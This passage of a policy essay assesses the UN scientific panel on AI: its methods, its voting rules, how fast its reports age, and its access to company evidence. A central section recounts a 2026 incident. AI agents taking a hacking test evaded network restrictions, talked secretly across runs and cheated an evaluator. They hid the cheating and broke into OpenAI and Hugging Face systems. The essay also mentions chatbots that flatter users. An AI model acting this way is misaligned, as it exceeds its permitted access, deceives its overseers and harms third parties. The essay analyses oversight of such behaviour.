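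The panel wrote that "AI chatbots have developed sycophancy, the art of offering exaggerated flattery", and that they did so to prolong conversations and create emotional attachment. This wording leaves out the companies that trained the chatbots. That matters when something goes wrong, because a court deciding who should compensate a bereaved family would start with the companies' choices. It would be clearer to say that companies trained chatbots on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer flattery.

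In other passages, the panel assigned responsibility to people and companies, as Salvaggio would want. It wrote that persuasion by AI is "engineered, not inevitable" and that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. It also called for legal incentives for companies to develop safer systems. The definition did not stop the panel from discussing human responsibility, but careless sentences could appear in the text without contradicting it.

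### Methods, confidence levels and minority statements

Most of the faults in the preliminary report would be easy to fix. A published method would state how the members choose subjects, search for studies, treat company evidence and settle disputes. Britain asked for something similar when the Assembly appointed the panel. Readers could check whether the members had followed the method, though following it would not guarantee correct findings. A member who disliked a finding would also find it harder to demand stricter evidence for that finding alone.

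Confidence levels like the IPCC's would help with claims like the one about task length. The panel could have written that the length of tidy software tasks that leading models complete half the time has been doubling every four to seven months (high confidence), and that other office work is following the same trend (low confidence). An official planning for changes in the civil service would learn more from the second claim than from the first. The panel would have to check its sources before rating them to avoid a mistake like the IPCC's about Himalayan glaciers.

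Minority statements would show where members disagree. But a member who works for a company or is favoured by a government could use one to cast doubt on an inconvenient finding, and newspapers may give one dissenter as much space as the other 39 members. Requiring dissenters to sign their statements and cite the evidence that persuaded them would limit this abuse. If a report said only that "some members disagreed", readers would have no way to judge whether the doubt was justified.

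*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggests that expert reports should include "all credible positions" on an issue. This would make agreement easier, because nobody would have to abandon a defensible view. But somebody has to decide which views are credible, and a minister who receives five positions with no indication of how many experts hold each may pick the most convenient.

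### What a two-thirds vote would change

Under the Oxford plan for the UN's annual report, written by Morse and two co-authors, a committee of 15 to 20 experts would agree on the report by consensus, and a council of 40 member states would then review it. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds vote of the council, or 27 votes.

The footnotes are the best part of this plan. If China or the United States disliked a finding about its companies, it could object publicly in a footnote, and the finding would stay in the text. At the IPCC's meeting in Berlin, findings were removed instead.

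The vote on the whole report is more troubling. It would also require two-thirds of the council, so 14 states could withhold approval from everything the experts had written. The plan makes the experts' text the default but does not explain what would happen if too few states approved the report. The UN AI Panel can already publish without governments' approval, and it would give up that freedom in return for their endorsement.

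A two-thirds rule might be more useful among the experts themselves. If 27 of the panel's 40 members could adopt a sentence, no single member could block or weaken it. The panel could also publish the count, because a finding that 38 members supported deserves more trust than one that 27 supported, and at present both would appear as "broad consensus". Governments learned more from the fallout committee's ten-to-three vote in 1958 than they would have from an agreed paragraph alone.

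But a vote gives every member equal weight, whatever their expertise. A robotics engineer's vote on what AI will do to wages would count as much as an economist's. The UN also chose the panel's members partly for regional balance, so they are not a fair sample of specialists in any one subject. The panel would do better to seek consensus first and vote only on sentences where that fails. It should then publish the result of each vote with the views of the members who work on the subject.

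## Whether a panel can keep pace and see what companies hold

Outside review, published methods and votes on disputed sentences would make the UN AI Panel's reports more reliable, but they take time, and a report is not much use to a government if companies have already replaced the models it describes. The panel's members also can't weigh evidence that a company has kept to itself.

### How much evidence a government needs

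The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called the evidence dilemma, the apparent choice between acting without good evidence and acting too late, "serious but not insurmountable". One reason to agree is that governments rarely need firm evidence to act.

Suppose a new kind of AI agent might do $3 billion of damage next year, and a safeguard to prevent it would cost $1 billion. If the chance of the damage is 20%, the expected loss is $600 million, which is less than the safeguard would cost. At 50%, the expected loss is $1.5 billion, and the safeguard is worth buying. The government only needs to know whether the chance is above one in three, so a rough estimate it receives in time to act is more useful than a definitive report that arrives after the damage.

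But a rough report may be wrong. If the true chance is 10% and a hasty panel estimates 50%, the government will spend $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $300 million. The safeguard may then be hard to abolish, because the firms that sell it will lobby to keep it. While the evidence is weak, it makes sense to prefer measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as a duty to report incidents.

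### How fast a report goes out of date

METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI agents can finish by the time skilled people need for them. The growth in this length gives a rough idea of how quickly a report ages. The length grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. According to Oweke, an assessment cycle usually takes three years at IPBES, the biodiversity body, and six to seven at the IPCC.

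| Time between reports | Growth if task length doubles every seven months | Growth if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| One year (UN AI Panel) | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| Three years (IPBES) | 35 times | 512 times |
| Six years (IPCC) | About 1,250 times | About 262,000 times |

All of these figures assume that the trend holds. In the most extreme case, if today's models can finish a one-hour task, models in six years could finish one that would take a person about 130 years of full-time work. That result is more a reason to distrust six-year extrapolations than to expect such a model. Companies may run short of chips or electricity, or long projects may need skills that METR's tasks do not measure. The one-year figures are much safer because they depend on a trend that began in 2019 lasting only one more year. But a model that can finish tasks eight times as long is not necessarily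 eight times as useful or dangerous.

Scores on a single test can change even faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test with small game-like environments whose rules the player must work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, as the foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3*. In November the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and the model scored 70.3% on the standard one.

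If an annual report had told governments in April 2026 that AI could hardly do this kind of reasoning, the statement would have been badly out of date by November, five months before the next report. Publishing the new score quickly would not have been enough, because somebody who understands the test has to explain which figure to use. An official who wants to know what a determined user could get out of the model should look at the 100%, while one comparing several companies' models should look at the 70.3%.

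Other findings, such as how employers respond to AI or how far to trust a company's tests of its own products, should stay useful for several years. The panel could therefore keep test scores on a web page that its staff update every month, and use the annual report for questions whose answers change more slowly. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that models of AI risk need institutions that can maintain and update them.

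### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes thematic briefs to keep pace with AI. The first, released on 21 September 2026, covers AI agents that were taking a test of hacking ability inside OpenAI. According to the panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the agents got round network restrictions and communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. The Decoder reported that the agents were after the answers to the test.

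OpenAI had several chances to notice. The dates up to 11 July come from *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), an article in Transformer, which covers AI policy.

- **Late May:** an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** another team, following up an automated alert, found more evidence of this activity.
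- **5 July:** an outage on the message board led OpenAI to open a security incident.
- **11 July:** the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI took about another week to work out what was happening, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.
- **Week of 20 July:** the public learned of the break-in, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*.
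- **26 August:** METR published an outside investigation, and OpenAI's technical report came out around the same time.

The brief came ten weeks after the break-in and less than four weeks after METR's investigation. In ten weeks, the length of the tasks agents can finish would grow by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5, so the brief was still current when governments received it.

But the panel could not have helped prevent the Hugging Face breach, because only OpenAI had the early signals between late May and early July. OpenAI accepts that those signals could have prevented the breach, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI itself first understood the incident, described in its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of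 models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. An "early-warning system" that relies on published evidence can warn governments about further incidents of a known kind, but probably not about the first incident of a new kind.

### What the panel had to go on

The panel drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. The investigation matters most because the people who did it were the only outsiders to examine the agents' records at OpenAI.

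Three people, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), reported in a post with the same title that the agents needed only four hours to find a way of cheating that worked on the whole test.

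The investigators could not read everything, so they gave much of the reading to an OpenAI model called Sol, which had taken part in the break-in. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". Jackson and Ford recount that the investigators could not use the unreleased model that had run 95% of the agents. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the activity had begun weeks earlier. Near the end of their work they received much fuller data, which greatly changed their view of what the agents were trying to do.

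OpenAI deserves credit for giving the investigators access, and METR reported that no redactions affected its conclusions other than those it identified. But the company under investigation chose both the investigators and the records. The panel had no better source on why the agents behaved as they did, so if the records were misleading, the brief could easily repeat the error.

### What the brief concluded

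In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel concluded that halting this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents.

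The panel said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, and the signals OpenAI missed support that well. Its graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. This is harder to establish because it depends partly on how one interprets what the agents wrote. The press release went further, saying that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a lot to conclude from an incident that outsiders had examined for six days, even with other research suggesting the same.

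The panel was more careful about the future and did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. It warned readers not to take this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. That restraint seems right given how much experts disagree, but a government deciding whether to pay for a safeguard needs some idea of the odds. The panel could have estimated something narrower, such as the chance of another break-in of this size within a year.

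Tucker and colleagues accuse the panel of blaming a model for a corporate failure and question why it chose this incident for its first brief. The choice is easy to defend, since Cotra, one of the investigators, described the incident as orders of magnitude larger and more complex than any previously documented misalignment incident. The brief also discusses making companies pay for harm, though it dwells on the difficulties, such as proving what caused the damage and deciding what counts as reasonable care.

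Their complaint about the brief's language is stronger. The panel explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for behaviour and did not imply a humanlike mind, but it also wrote that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. A transcript can't prove willingness, but it can still be useful evidence, because an agent that writes about tampering with a log may be about to tamper with one, whatever its inner state.

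### How much review the brief received

The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version", and its announcement mentioned no outside review. Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. There were signs of haste, including a quotation in the press release that repeated most of a sentence.

Publishing first and reviewing later is reasonable, and others had suggested versions of it before the panel existed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed that working groups release preliminary drafts of reports on timely subjects, then finalise them after consulting the main expert committee. The AI Policy Lab wanted flexible working groups for urgent issues, supported by the advisory board it had proposed.

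The panel has promised to post updated versions and list the earlier ones, so readers can see what changed. Setting a deadline would be better still. Under international aviation rules, the state that investigates a serious crash sends out a preliminary report within 30 days and aims to publish a final one within a year. Airlines can act on the preliminary report, knowing that it isn't final.

Nine days after the brief came out, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed from AI systems (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). The panel's brief is much more useful to a ministry that cannot summon METR than to American lawmakers, who could question METR in person.

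### Ways to see what companies hold

The panel may form working groups and consult outside experts informally, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but it cannot make a company hand over data or a model. This is a minor obstacle when anyone can use the model, but a serious one in situations like the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI never released the main model and has since deactivated it.

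Four remedies could give the panel better evidence, at different costs.

| Remedy | Cost in secrecy | Cost in money | Who has to consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with government AI institutes | Members may learn things they cannot publish | Low | The institute's government, and usually the company |
| A trusted third party that holds confidential data | Readers must trust summaries of data they cannot see | Moderate | Companies, unless a law obliges them to report |
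| Legal powers like those of drug and aviation regulators | Trade secrets stay with the regulator | High | Each state's legislature, or many states by treaty |
| A testing arm of the panel's own | Companies set terms for unreleased models | Probably the highest for the panel itself | UN member states, and companies for unreleased models |

Agreements with institutes would be the quickest to arrange, because the institutes already have test results. But most of their access depends on companies' goodwill. If a British official passed confidential results to 40 people from 37 countries, the next company might be less willing to share. The European Commission appointed the EU's scientific panel on 1 June 2026, and that panel also advises on evaluation methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The two panels could usefully compare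 methods, even if the European one had to keep companies' data confidential.

A trusted third party would collect incident reports from many companies, remove names and trade secrets, and publish the patterns it finds. NASA's reporting system for aviation does something similar with near misses. A good argument for such a system, made in the brief on Hugging Face, is that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Jackson and colleagues also recommend disclosure in tiers, which could mean a public summary and fuller evidence for vetted experts.

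The vetting would be difficult for a UN body. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, foreigners needed a licence to use it, and only two of the panel's members are listed as Americans. Companies would also worry about showing their training methods to a member from a rival firm. The panel would probably have to accept a summary from the third party and label any finding that relied on it.

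Companies have begun to give trusted outsiders access, but on terms the companies set. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Because the company decides how much access to give, it can also reduce it. According to Cotra, the science of losing control of AI is also too young for auditors to have settled methods. Even an assessor with full access might therefore not know what to look for.

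Legal powers would remove a company's choice over what to share. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has seen its trial data. After a plane crash, investigators can take the flight recorders and question the airline's staff. Under an international treaty, the state where the plane came down normally leads the investigation, and the states where it was designed and built may take part. The stated purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. A similar treaty for AI would give Kenya a right it does not have now, to investigate if an American company's AI agents broke into a Kenyan hospital's computer systems. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

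Foreign investigators would need the US government's consent to enter OpenAI, and it is unlikely to give it, since it called even an advisory panel an overreach. Safety laws also tend to cover products on sale, and the main model in this incident was never on sale. Constantin points out that Europe's rules may not cover it. Legal powers don't guarantee independence either. The US aviation regulator left much of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the planes crashed within five months of each other.

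### Whether the panel should test models itself

If the panel had its own laboratory, it could run tests that national institutes neglect, such as checking whether a chatbot's safeguards work in Tigrinya. But a laboratory on the scale of Britain's institute would cost tens of millions of pounds a year, and the panel relies on four donors. Even then, the laboratory would need a company's permission to test an unreleased model.

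A better argument for staying out of testing is that a panel with its own results would have an interest in defending them. If its laboratory found that a safeguard worked and a university found that it did not, the panel's members would have to judge between their own staff and an outsider, and the university would have good reason to doubt their fairness. Companies could also pressure the panel by threatening to withdraw their models from its laboratory. And the panel would need a new mandate, since the General Assembly limited it to existing research. States that reopened the terms to add a laboratory might also add a plenary of governments.

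When the panel does no testing of its own, it is bound by the limits of other people's investigations, as it was with METR's six days at OpenAI. It could partly make up for this by putting the same written questions to every frontier developer each year and publishing the answers, including refusals. It could ask, for example, how many times the company's agents had reached the internet without permission. If a company declined to answer a question that its rivals had answered, governments would have much better reason to suspect bad news than they have when a system card leaves something out.
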